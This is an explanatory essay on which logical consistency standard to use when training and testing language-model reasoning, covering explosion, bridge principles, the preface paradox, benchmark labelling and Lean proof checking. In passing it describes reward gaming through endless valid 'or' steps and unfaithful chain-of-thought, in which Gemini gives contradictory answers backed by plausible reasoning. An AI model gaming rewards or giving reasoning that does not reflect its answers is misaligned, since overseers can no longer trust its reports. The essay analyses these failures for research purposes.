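# Choosing the logical consistency standard for training and testing language-model reasoning

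## What has to be decided, and the logic needed to decide it

A set of statements is logically consistent if all of them could be true together. Language models often have to reason from inconsistent statements, for example when two documents disagree or a sensor gives a false reading. Anyone who trains or tests a model on reasoning therefore needs a consistency norm, which is a rule for which combinations of statements a reasoner may accept together and what to do when a combination breaks the rule. Classical logic, the kind most university courses teach, supplies one such norm. Alternatives include probability theory, theories of belief revision, and paraconsistent logics, which tolerate contradictions. These standards can give different right answers to the same question, so the choice of standard can determine whether an answer is rewarded or penalized.

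Suppose a maintenance report contains four premises:

- The valve is open (A).
- If the valve is open, the tank drains (A→B).
- The tank is not draining (¬B).
- The pump is on (C).

An operator pastes the report into a model and asks whether the valve is open, whether the tank is draining, whether the pump is on, and whether the alarm is sounding. D is the statement that the alarm is sounding. The report never mentions the alarm.

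Something in the report must be wrong, but the report doesn't show what. The valve indicator may have stuck, the level gauge may have failed, or a blocked pipe may have made the rule about draining false. A model could affirm A because the report states it, deny A because the other premises rule it out, or decline to answer. It has the same choice with B. C looks safe to affirm because no other premise affects it, though a cautious operator might distrust everything in a report with a known error. D looks unanswerable. People defend all of these reactions, and comparing them takes a little logic.

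### Validity, consistency and explosion

An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every possible situation in which all its premises are true. Validity in this sense is classical logic's consequence relation, which specifies which conclusions follow from which premises. A valid argument can have false premises. For example, "the valve is open; if the valve is open, the tank drains; so the tank drains" is valid even when the valve is shut. Logicians call this pattern modus ponens.

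The sign ¬ stands for negation. In classical logic every statement is either true or false, and ¬B is true exactly when B is false. A model's answer of "unknown" is therefore best understood to mean that neither B nor ¬B follows from the information available to it.

The arrow in A→B is the material conditional, which means "not A, or B" and is false only when A is true and B is false. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) uses the example of a daffodil. The rule "if it is a flower, it is mortal" excludes only the combination of flower and not mortal. This reading of "if" is weaker than the usual one. It makes the rule about the valve true whenever the valve is shut, whatever the tank does. An engineer who writes such a rule probably means something about how the plant works, and may well mean that the rule normally holds.

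Under these definitions, the report is inconsistent. If A is true and B is false, then A→B is false, so no assignment of truth values makes all the premises true. Derivation leads to the same result. B follows from A and A→B, which contradicts the premise ¬B, and ¬A follows from A→B and ¬B, which contradicts the premise A. Any two of the three premises about the valve and tank are compatible, so a program that compared premises only two at a time would miss the conflict. Dropping any one of the three restores consistency, and C plays no part in the conflict.

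A set of beliefs has deductive closure if it contains everything that follows from it. Closure is a large demand even in harmless cases, since A alone entails "A or D", "A or not D", and so on without end. Still, the closure of consistent premises leaves things out. If the report had contained only A, A→B and C, its closure would include B but neither D nor ¬D. With ¬B added, the classical closure contains every statement whatever. This is the principle of explosion, and the usual derivation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* credits to the logician C. I. Lewis, is short:

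1. A. (premise)
2. ¬A. (from A→B and ¬B)
3. A or D. (from A, because an "or" statement needs only one true part)
4. D. (from "A or D" and ¬A)

The final step is a disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "P or Q" and "not P" to "Q". The derivation works for any statement D, so replacing D with ¬D gives a similar four-line proof that the alarm is silent. *Qiana* (2026), a paper on a formal language for representing what different people believe, gives another example, in which contradictory premises about whether Juliet is dead entail that Elvis is alive.

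Explosion also follows directly from the definition of validity. An argument is invalid only if some situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. Inconsistent premises are true in no situation, so no counterexample can exist. *Generalized Explosion Principles* (2025) likewise treats explosion as the result of premises that nothing can satisfy. Blocking explosion therefore requires changing the account of logical consequence, which means giving up a step in the derivation above. The step usually given up is disjunctive syllogism. But if A→B just means "not A, or B", then modus ponens is itself a disjunctive syllogism and has to be given up too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a logic without disjunctive syllogism needs a different definition of "if".

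The same article distinguishes two faults that always occur together in classical logic. A theory is inconsistent if some statement and its negation are both derivable in it, and trivial if every statement is derivable in it. Paraconsistent logicians hold that a theory can be inconsistent without being trivial. Entailment alone also doesn't determine what anyone should say after reading a report. D follows from the valve report, for example, but no sensible operator would evacuate the building for that reason. Getting from what follows to what someone should say requires a bridge principle, a statement linking entailment to belief or inference.

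### Where contradictions turn up

The contradiction in the valve report is in the prompt, the text a user or program gives the model. Contradictions also arise between a model's separate answers, within the reasoning it writes before answering, and between the prompt and what it learned in training. The location matters because consistency is a property of a set of statements, and whoever chooses the standard has to decide which statements to include.

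In artificial tests, the set of statements in a prompt is obvious. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, build prompts much like the valve report, with a chain of five if-then rules, a starting fact, and a premise denying something that the chain implies halfway along. Real documents are less clear. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) sorts conflicts within a prompt into six types: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. Several of these need not be logical contradictions. Two inspection reports from different days can both have been true when written, and "in France" does not conflict with "in Paris". Whether a prompt is inconsistent therefore depends on how someone interprets it before applying any logic.

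Conflict across separate answers has attracted more attention. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a survey of the field, give two examples. LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023, answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?" Macaw, an older question-answering model, agreed that a magpie is a bird and that a bird has wings, then denied that a magpie has wings. (The survey takes the second example from Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, where the bird is a sparrow and the question is about feet.)

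The albatross answers are hard to defend. The magpie answers contradict each other only if "a bird has wings" means that every bird does. The same pattern of yes, yes and no is correct when the questions are about penguins and the ability to fly. Calling the magpie answers inconsistent therefore requires a decision to read a generalisation as a strict rule. That decision is harmless for magpies, but a developer who generates thousands of test items from a template applies it to all of them, including any that resemble the penguin case.

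Both models are long out of date, and newer ones are more consistent, though not fully. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 questions and reworded each in four ways, such as by adding a double negation or turning "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P". In runs from April 2026, GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 86.6% of them. This measure is stricter than freedom from contradiction, because a model that makes the same mistake in all five versions also fails. Models can also contradict themselves when making comparisons. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked models which event came first in many pairs, and found loops in which X precedes Y, Y precedes Z, and Z precedes X. As in the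 valve report, any two of those answers are compatible, but the three together are not. On one set of dates, nearly 15% of o4-mini's comparisons conflicted with the overall order its own answers suggested, compared with under 4% for DeepSeek-R1.

A model can contradict itself even when its written reasoning looks good. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and separately whether the salt flat is south of the river. The model answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200, and no to the second 126 times out of 200. In the paper's example, the model compared hemispheres in one chain of reasoning and argued in the other that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and a reader who saw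 only one of these chains would accept it.

Contradictions inside a single chain are harder to define. Good reasoning often involves assuming A, deriving an absurdity from it and then rejecting A, so a chain can contain both A and ¬A without the model endorsing both. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for "unresolved" contradictions and records backtracking separately. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, also distinguishes reasoning that contains incompatible lines of argument from an answer that reverses the conclusion of the reasoning. Her automated scanner, which uses Claude Opus 4.6 as its judge, caught most of the reversals in a 60-transcript test set but correctly classified none of the five cases of contradictory reasoning. Five cases is very few, and she suspects that some were too subtle, but the result suggests that a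 developer who wants to penalise contradictions within a chain cannot yet rely on a model to find them.

The remaining kind of conflict is between the prompt and what the model learned in training. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) names updated information as a common cause. The world changes after training ends, and a newer document contradicts what the model learned. The model's side of the contradiction is not written down anywhere, so a developer can only estimate it by questioning the model without the document, and the answer may vary with the wording of the question. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes that variation mainly to training data that conflicts with itself.

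### How a norm gets into a model

Training usually runs in stages. In pretraining, a program feeds the model very large amounts of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns higher probability to the word that comes next. This favours consistency only to the extent that the text is consistent. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller collection of prompts with chosen answers. Both stages adjust the parameters to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the output is from the target. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure assigns each one a reward, and the updates make high-scoring answers more probable. The reward may come from human raters, a second model trained to predict their preferences, or a symbolic program or proof checker. A reward from a symbolic program or proof checker is called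 an oracle reward.

A consistency norm can enter at several points:

- Dataset labels. Many logic datasets pair a set of premises with a statement and a label of true, false or unknown, and somebody has to decide which label D gets. Even consistent premises force such choices. Cheng and colleagues discuss an item in which any person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry reads *Walden*. A symbolic solver cannot conclude that Harry gains knowledge, because no premise states that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book. Labelling the conclusion "true" lets background knowledge in, and labelling it "unknown" keeps it out.
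- Loss functions. Calanzone and colleagues penalise a model for putting probability on combinations of answers that break a rule. For A→B, the penalty falls if the model becomes less confident of A or more confident of B, so the rule settles what may not go together and leaves open which belief should give way. If a developer fed in the whole valve report as a single rule, no combination would satisfy it and the penalty would be infinite whatever the model believed.
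- Preference pairs. A rater sees two answers about the valve, one affirming that it is open and one pointing out the conflict, and marks the better one. The rater may never think of this as logic. Preferences can be inconsistent too, and the survey describes a method, REPAIR, that cleans up noisy comparisons by fitting them to a ranking before training on them.
- Rewards. A classical theorem prover commonly tests whether D follows by adding ¬D to the premises and searching for a contradiction. In the valve report it can find one without using ¬D at all, and the same happens when it tests ¬D. A careless reward program would then pay for "true" or "false" depending on which test its author happened to put first.
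- Test scoring. The person who writes the scoring rule decides whether an answer counts alone or together with related answers, and whether declining to answer can be correct. In Gu and Chen's data, GPT-5.4-mini scores 98.9% on the original questions and 60.3% when all five versions must be right.

All of these decisions can be made without naming a logic. Islam and colleagues are unusually open about theirs. Their benchmark counts "Indeterminate" as the correct answer when the premises conflict. They describe this as an operational label for abstaining, and note that in classical logic such premises entail any proposition (explosion). They also point out that the prompt offers the three labels without any instruction to choose "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. A model that follows the chain of rules to "True" has made a classically valid inference but gets no credit for it. It may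 have missed the contradiction, or noticed it and understood the labels differently, and we can't tell which from the score. A labeller who has never heard of explosion and marks D "unknown" because that seems sensible has made the same choice as these researchers without disclosing it. The label still rejects explosion as a guide to answering, and training on it pushes a model to reject it too.

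## What logic can demand of a reasoner

A reasoner can mark D "unknown" when the valve report classically entails it without rejecting classical logic, because a consequence relation contains no instruction to believe, assert or infer anything. The philosopher Gilbert Harman made the best-known case for separating logical consequence from rules for reasoning in *Change in View* (1986), and much of the later literature is an attempt to answer him.

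### Dropping a premise instead of drawing the conclusion

Suppose an operator believes that a valve is open (A) and that if it is open, the tank is draining (A→B). The operator knows that these beliefs together entail that the tank is draining (B), but then looks at the tank and sees that it isn't. Modus ponens is still valid, but believing B would now be foolish. The operator would sensibly stop believing either A or A→B. The entailment shows only that A, A→B and ¬B cannot all be true. Harman concluded that the principles of logic describe relations between statements and are not rules for changing one's mind, which can involve removing beliefs as well as adding them.

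The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* reduces the view under attack to two principles: people ought to believe whatever their beliefs entail, and they ought to avoid inconsistent beliefs. The operator at the tank is a counterexample to the first principle. John Broome added another. Every statement entails itself, so the first principle would oblige people to believe whatever they already believe, including wild guesses.

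Harman also objected that anyone who followed the principle would fill their mind with useless conclusions such as "the valve is open or pigs can fly". A similar problem could arise in training. If a developer rewarded every valid new step in a chain of reasoning, a model could keep earning rewards indefinitely by writing "or" statements, all of which a proof checker would accept.

These objections make explosion less worrying. Someone who believes the whole valve report and follows the first principle must believe both that the alarm is sounding and that it is silent. That is absurd, but the principle was flawed even for consistent beliefs, so a classical logician can give it up and keep explosion.

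### Three bridge principles and the valve report

Some weaker bridge principle might still survive. In an unpublished paper of 2004, the philosopher John MacFarlane laid out the candidates. Each begins "if these premises entail this conclusion" and continues with a claim about what to believe. They differ in three respects:

- Strength. The principle can state an obligation, a permission or a mere reason, which other reasons can outweigh.
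- Polarity. A positive principle concerns believing the conclusion. A negative one concerns not disbelieving it, and a person with no opinion satisfies that.
- Scope. With narrow scope, anyone who believes the premises ought to believe the conclusion. With wide scope, the obligation covers the whole combination, and giving up a premise is another way to meet it. MacFarlane also allows a version in which anyone who *ought* to believe the premises ought to believe the conclusion.

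There are eighteen principles in total. Applying three of them to an operator who believes all four premises of the report is enough to show how much the choice matters.

Harman attacked the narrow, positive obligation. It implies that the operator ought to believe B, ¬A, D and ¬D, which is indefensible.

The wide, negative obligation forbids believing the premises of a valid argument while disbelieving its conclusion. The operator, who believes A and A→B but disbelieves B, is already in breach of it. Giving up any one of the three conflicting premises ends the breach, and the principle doesn't specify which. Giving one up also prevents explosion, because the report then no longer entails D. If the operator keeps all three, they remain in breach over B whatever they believe about the alarm. However, a model that believes A and A→B but answers "unknown" when asked about B complies with the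 principle, so it would be a poor basis for rewarding deduction.

Under the narrow, positive reason principle, the operator has some reason to believe each consequence of the report. For B this is attractive, because the valve indicator is a reason to think the tank is draining and the gauge is a reason to think it isn't. But by explosion the operator also has a reason to believe that the alarm is sounding, although nothing in the report bears on the alarm. Explosion does seem to be a problem for this principle, which philosophers have argued about more than any other in the dispute.

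### Whether explosion gives bad advice

Many defenders of paraconsistent logic argue from this kind of trouble. People often have inconsistent beliefs, but they plainly may not believe anything they please, so explosion cannot be a law of logic. Steinberger (2016), in *Explosion and the normativity of logic*, examined the bridge principles that might support this argument and found each one either too strong to be plausible or too weak to produce the absurd result. Pinder (2017), in *A normative argument against explosion*, replied that the version using the reason principle survives this criticism. Colin Caret later defended a similar argument, that the falsity of explosion best explains why scientists who work with inconsistent theories draw conclusions selectively. The usual example is Niels Bohr's early model of the atom, from which nobody inferred every possible claim about electrons.

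Sgaravatti (2025) answers both in *Explosion and Reasoning*. He suggests that people refrain from the inference because it would be hopeless even if it were valid. Anyone who knowingly derives D from the contradiction in the valve report must see that the same method would have yielded ¬D, so the resulting belief could be true only by luck. If inconsistent beliefs do provide reasons to believe everything, he argues, these reasons are "inert", because any attempt to use one defeats it. He adds that dropping explosion wouldn't fully explain the scientists' restraint. Most paraconsistent logicians allow classical reasoning where they take the subject to be consistent, and a person who is wrong about that could still derive any conclusion.

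This seems a good explanation of why people don't infer everything, but inert reasons are harder to accept. A reason that nobody could ever use is hard to distinguish from no reason at all, so it may be simpler to reject the reason principle. Sgaravatti also finds the principle more doubtful than its users suppose.

His explanation also depends on the reasoner noticing that it is exploiting a contradiction. A theorem prover can't notice this, so a developer who uses one to compute rewards has to test the premises for consistency first. The explanation also doesn't cover a reasoner who unknowingly exploits a contradiction through a long series of valid steps. Sgaravatti holds that the conclusion could then look reasonable to the reasoner. That doesn't help someone whose model has read 300 pages of maintenance records with a conflict buried in them.

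His argument is about adding beliefs, and he exempts supposition. In an exercise about what would follow if the four premises were true, a logician who accepts explosion can answer that D would follow.

### Whether logic is normative at all

Russell (2020), in *Logic isn't normative*, goes further than Harman. She distinguishes three ways a theory can be entangled with norms and argues that logic is entangled only in the weakest way, which does not require logic itself to be normative. Similarly, facts about the strength of steel matter to anyone who wants a bridge to stand, but they are not themselves normative. Massolo (2023) describes the charge behind this position as one of committing a naturalistic fallacy, deriving an "ought" from an "is".

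MacFarlane's *Is Logic a Normative Discipline?* finds a similar structure in the work of Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, who held that the laws of logic prescribe how people ought to think. On MacFarlane's reading, the prescription "don't judge that a thing is not identical to itself" comes from the descriptive law that everything is identical to itself, together with the instruction not to judge what isn't true. That instruction isn't part of logic. On this account, the obligation to avoid the valve contradiction comes from wanting true beliefs about the plant, and logic contributes the fact that three of the report's premises can't all be true.

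Russell was responding to an objection to logical pluralism, the view that more than one logic is correct. If logic imposes no requirements on reasoners, two correct logics cannot impose conflicting ones. *Non-normative logical pluralism and the revenge of the normativity objection* (2020) replies that the difficulty returns. If an argument is valid in one correct logic and invalid in another, a person who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion is making a mistake by the first logic's being correct, whether or not logic has any authority over belief. A developer faces a cruder version of this problem, since a dataset item has room for only one label for D, however many logics are correct.

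Part of the disagreement comes from confusing different kinds of "ought". In *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, Steinberger (2018) distinguishes directives, which guide a person who is deciding what to think, from evaluations, which measure a result against a standard, and appraisals, which credit or blame the person. Harman's objections apply mainly to directives. "Believe only consistent things" is useless advice to someone who can't find the inconsistency, but consistency can still be a standard for judging the result. A benchmark can therefore count an inconsistent set of answers as a fault without implying that the model could have avoided it, whereas an instruction in a prompt needs to be something the model can follow.

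Niko Kolodny doubts that consistency matters for its own sake. He thinks the only fault in holding contradictory beliefs is that at least one of them must go against the evidence. An operator who restores consistency by disbelieving a gauge known to be accurate is no better off. Broome objects that this assumes the evidence always settles which belief should go. Recent work on language models partly fits Kolodny's view. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models obey the law of total probability, which requires the probability of an event to equal the weighted average of its probabilities in the different possible cases. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between models, and persistent incoherence on an item was a sign of error, so contradictions can help developers find mistakes. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that a developer can test many axioms of rational choice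 from a model's answers alone, without labels, but that coherence is not sufficient for good behaviour. Rewarding consistency alone would also reward a coherent set of false answers.

### A book with a hundred claims

Wanting true beliefs doesn't always favour consistency either. In 1965 David Makinson described an author who believes every claim in a carefully researched book but admits in the preface that it must contain mistakes. If the book makes 100 independent claims and the author rightly gives each a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so at least one is probably false. With 500 such claims, that probability is below 0.01. The author's belief that some claim is false is inconsistent with believing every claim.

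Removing any single belief would restore consistency, as in the valve report, but here that looks like a mistake because no claim is more suspect than the others and each is almost certainly true. The author would have to cut 32 of the 100 claims to make an error-free book more likely than not, and all but five to be 95% sure that the book had no errors.

Closure fails here too, because the claims jointly entail that all of them are true, yet the author should doubt that they are. MacFarlane accepts that the author has two real obligations and cannot meet both. Others treat the logical obligation as only a reason, which modesty about one's own mistakes can outweigh. David Christensen, in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), argues that logic properly governs degrees of belief and that neither closure nor consistency binds all-or-nothing belief in general. Sgaravatti quotes the philosopher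 Jaakko Hirvelä's judgement that the mainstream now accepts that belief in an inconsistent set of statements can be justified. Some who accept this, including Christensen, still deny that anyone can rationally believe the conjunction of the whole set.

Hartry Field proposes a bridge principle for degrees of belief that makes the author's case precise. Under this principle, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion, meaning one minus the degree of belief in it, should not exceed the total uncertainty of the premises. A reasoner who believes A and A→B to degree 0.9 each should believe B to at least degree 0.8. With 100 premises each believed to degree 0.99, the uncertainties add up to 1, so the principle permits any degree of belief in the conclusion.

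The same arithmetic distinguishes the preface from the valve report. If *n* statements cannot all be true, at most *n* − 1 of them are true in any situation, so their probabilities add up to at most *n* − 1. The probabilities of three conflicting premises can therefore average at most 2/3, and nobody can coherently give all three a probability of 0.9. The probabilities of the author's 101 beliefs can average up to 100/101, or about 0.99. Explosion also becomes harmless, because the probabilities of the three valve premises add up to at most 2. Their uncertainties then add up to at least 1, so Field's principle places no constraint on beliefs about the alarm.

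A developer who penalises every inconsistency equally would treat the two cases as equally bad. If a well-calibrated model with 99% accuracy answers 100 hard questions and is then asked whether all its answers were right, it should say "probably not". Under a strict consistency penalty, it would score better by claiming that they were all right or by withdrawing a good answer. Penalising only contradictions among a few confident statements avoids this, and would still catch the albatross answers, where a model affirmed both a statement and its negation.

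### Limits on what a reasoner can check

Finding a contradiction also takes work. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer testing a set of beliefs with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. The computer checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even in twenty billion years, it could not finish the table for 138 independent statements, which has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ rows. Modern solvers avoid listing every row and can handle many far larger problems, but the worst cases are still hard. Closure is no easier. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a statement of arithmetic whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. Someone who accepts the axioms can hardly be faulted for not believing that statement.

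Cherniak concluded that a rational agent has to make some, but not all, of the useful inferences available to it and remove some, but not all, of its inconsistencies. This standard fits real reasoners but does not define "some". Another proposal limits the obligation to entailments that the reasoner knows about. Its drawback is that a model that never looks for contradictions never violates the norm. For testing, it is better to set the required amount of work in advance. For example, a developer can require a model to find any conflict that takes at most five steps to derive, and publish that limit with the scores.

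### Which models a coherence norm binds

The argument so far has assumed a reasoner with beliefs. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber et al., 2024) asks whether norms of coherence apply to language models at all. It distinguishes an irrational reasoner, which breaks norms that apply to it, from an arational thing, such as a toaster, to which no such norms apply. It argues that a model that has only been pretrained is arational.

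They argue that a false belief is defective because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. Pretraining adjusts a model's internal states to predict text, so a false representation of the world that improved the predictions would serve its purpose and wouldn't be defective. They conclude that these states aren't beliefs, even if they represent the world. They add that the training text contradicts itself, unlike the world people learn from, so requiring coherence would interfere with learning it.

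Fine-tuning can make a norm of consistency apply to a language model. When human raters reward truthful answers, representing the truth becomes part of the function of the model's internal states. Inconsistent beliefs can't all be true, so the model's beliefs should then be consistent. A similar argument applies to degrees of belief. Hofweber and colleagues think that training a model on text chosen for its truth, or connecting it to a camera, might have the same effect. They concede that raters reward the answers that seem true to them, and some of those answers may be false.

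Contradictory training text is a weaker reason to exempt pretrained models from logical consistency than it looks. One web page may state that a river flows north and another that it flows south, but the facts about what each page contains are consistent, so a model that predicts both pages correctly has learned something coherent about them. The case for exempting pretrained models therefore has to rest on the claim that their states aim at prediction rather than truth, which means inferring a state's purpose from the training objective. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, criticise people who dismiss language models as "just" something simple without specifying what capacity the models lack. Hofweber and colleagues do specify it, so the criticism only partly applies to them.

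In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues studied models that had only been pretrained. Using a separate conversation for each measurement, they measured the probability a model assigned to two rival hypotheses before and after seeing evidence, and to the evidence under each hypothesis. Larger models came closer to the update that probability theory prescribes. This suggests that learning to predict inconsistent text can itself produce some coherence, but it doesn't show that a norm binds the models, since a thing can meet a standard that doesn't apply to it. The study also treats text in the prompt as evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the view of Hofweber and colleagues that norms for updating don't yet apply to language models because it is unclear what would count as evidence for them. A model that reads a gauge through a software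 tool is arguably receiving evidence.

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their account is hard to test. A fine-tuned model that contradicts itself may have failed to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may have accurately learned text that contains contradictions. They propose pretraining models from scratch on partly synthetic text with a known amount of contradiction. In a companion study with Peter Hase as lead author, a model's probabilities tracked the amount of incoherence in its data, which they take largely as a sign that rational norms are effective. But a program that only learned how often each continuation occurs would show the same pattern. A more informative experiment would start from that pretrained model, reward truthful answers on some topics, and test whether contradictions also disappeared on others.

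Applying a consistency standard to a model's beliefs also depends on what counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make coherence one of the conditions an internal representation must meet to be belief-like. On that approach, a sufficiently incoherent model has no beliefs, so it isn't breaking a norm of belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asks whether beliefs belong to the base model, to one running instance with its own prompt, or to a persona the model adopts. It finds that beliefs change meaningfully as a model deliberates, which favours sometimes treating instances as separate believers. If so, the opposite answers Gemini gave about the river and the salt flat may be a disagreement between instances rather than a contradiction within one believer. The same paper reports that the most capable models are much less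 prone to giving incompatible answers when the framing of a decision changes.

A developer can act without settling these questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a tradition that applies logical norms to public assertion, on the grounds that people put statements forward for others to use as evidence. An operator will use a model's answers about the valve as evidence whether or not the model believes them, which is enough reason to want the answers to be consistent. By the same reasoning, nobody should penalise a model for contradictions in a quarrel it writes between two fictional engineers, because their statements aren't put forward as evidence.

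### Decisions to record before choosing a logic

Two developers can both adopt classical logic and still label the valve report differently. The following decisions, which no logic makes for them, account for most of the difference:

- Whether the model is to suppose the premises or judge them. In an exercise about supposition, "true" is a defensible classical answer for D. In a report that someone will act on, it is not.
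- Which statements have to be consistent with each other. The set might cover one answer, one conversation or every conversation with the model, and quotations, fiction and assumptions made for the sake of argument need to be outside it.
- Which answers are available. A single label "unknown" hides the difference between A, about which the report conflicts, and D, about which it contains nothing.
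- Whether the norm forbids combinations or requires conclusions. A model that answers "unknown" to everything never breaks a prohibition, so a developer who uses one has to reward useful conclusions separately.
- How hard the model has to look for a conflict, and whether a conflict spread over a hundred near-certain claims counts against it.
- What decides which premise to give up. Logic treats the valve indicator, the gauge and the rule about draining alike, so any preference has to come from evidence about them, such as how often each has been wrong. If the developer has no such evidence, the label shouldn't reward a model for picking one.

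## Using classical deduction as the standard

A developer who adopts classical logic can get the labels for a reasoning test from a program. A person or a language model translates the text into formulas, and an automated theorem prover tries to derive each statement to be labeled, and its negation, from the premises. The label is "true" if the prover derives the statement, "false" if it derives the negation, and "unknown" if neither follows.

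*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses these definitions in a test of 2,880 problems, but starts from the formulas. A program writes a set of rules with known consequences. A language model translates the rules into English sentences about food, animals, universities or mathematics, then translates the English back into formulas. A prover called Vampire checks that the label is unchanged, and if it isn't, the program requests a new translation. Because the same model translates in both directions, a sentence that it consistently misreads could still pass the check.

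### Why the premises need checking first

The definitions work only if the premises are consistent. From the valve report, a prover can derive A and ¬A, B and ¬B, and by explosion C, ¬C, D and ¬D. The report contains no evidence that the pump is off, yet "the pump is not on" follows too. All eight statements therefore meet the definitions of both "true" and "false". As with rewards, the label then depends on which test the program runs first, and the finished dataset contains no sign of the problem.

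The remedy is to test first whether the premises are satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of truth values makes them all true. The valve report has four letters and so only 16 possible assignments, none of which works. Alternatively, the program can run two tests for every statement S and compare the results:

| Can the premises and S all be true? | Can the premises and ¬S all be true? | Label for S |
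|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| No | No | None, because the premises contradict each other |

S is either true or false in any situation that makes the premises true, so two "no" answers mean that no situation makes the premises true.

Most datasets of this kind use first-order logic, which adds "every" and "some" to the connectives used so far. No program can decide for every set of first-order formulas whether it is consistent. A prover may run out of time, but that doesn't justify the label "unknown", which means that no proof exists. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem in principle by using only properties of single things, such as "x is a vehicle", and no relations, such as "x is heavier than y". Logic restricted in this way is decidable, so a suitable program always reaches an answer eventually.

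On consistent problems, the best models now give the classical answer nearly every time. Zheng and colleagues tested chains of up to 20 steps, with up to 20 irrelevant rules added. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 99.0% correctly and GPT-5.4 97.4% when set to reason at length. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 answered 60.3% correctly and labeled 87.7% of the false statements "unknown". The researchers attribute errors like these partly to a tendency to reason forward from the premises and answer "unknown" when that doesn't reach the conclusion.

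One of their items shows how much the labels depend on keeping background knowledge out. A premise states that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the question is whether it follows that no natural number is a Mersenne number (one less than a power of 2). The label is "unknown", because nothing in the premises settles it. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered "true" on the grounds that Mersenne numbers are odd. But if facts of arithmetic are allowed in, the trouble is worse than one wrong label. The number 3 is odd, so the premise contradicts arithmetic and every answer follows. A developer who writes false premises into a test therefore has to tell the model to reason from the premises alone. (A test called RULEBREAKERS does the reverse and rewards models for rejecting formally valid conclusions that clash with common knowledge.)

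### Computer-checked mathematics

Classical deduction is attractive mainly because it preserves truth. If the premises are true, every conclusion that follows from them is true, however long the argument. Long arguments need this because even rare errors add up. If each step of a 30,000-step proof is right with probability 0.9999, the whole proof has only about a 5% chance of being right. A proof checker removes this problem by examining every step. The most prominent at present is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones.

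In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, and mathematicians expected a computer-checkable version to take years. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude models wrote one in 11 days, using Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, and that people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. The proof relies on Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that the goal matches the theorem's statement in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

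Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London with the same goal, said the proof has "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from it, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. Models have also found new results. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had shown that at least 67.2% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where the Riemann hypothesis places them, and had written a formally verifiable proof. The previous lower bound was 41.6%.

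This is strong evidence for using classical deduction as the standard when the problem is a consistent formal statement. The kernel can check 13 million lines, which no human reader could do.

The people and agents working on the Fermat proof still had to guard against explosion. During the work, the agents' shared platform checked each theorem separately and assumed the theorems it depended on, so a false lemma could have supported an accepted proof of anything. Agents usually reviewed each statement for truth before anyone worked on it, and caught several false ones. On the last day, a false lemma got past one reviewer, but another agent found a counterexample before anyone had used the lemma in a proof. The final recheck recompiled everything and confirmed that there were no circular dependencies, which could have let two false lemmas "prove" each other.

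Errors in the software are also dangerous, because in classical logic any statement can be derived from a contradiction. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, in which Lean's definition of a minor text operation and the compiled version of that operation gave different results. Together, the two results produced a contradiction, from which the company's researchers derived Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers, in a few lines. The bug wasn't in the kernel, and anyone who used Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen an extra one, added because the proof relied on the compiler. Anthropic's proof has no such axiom.

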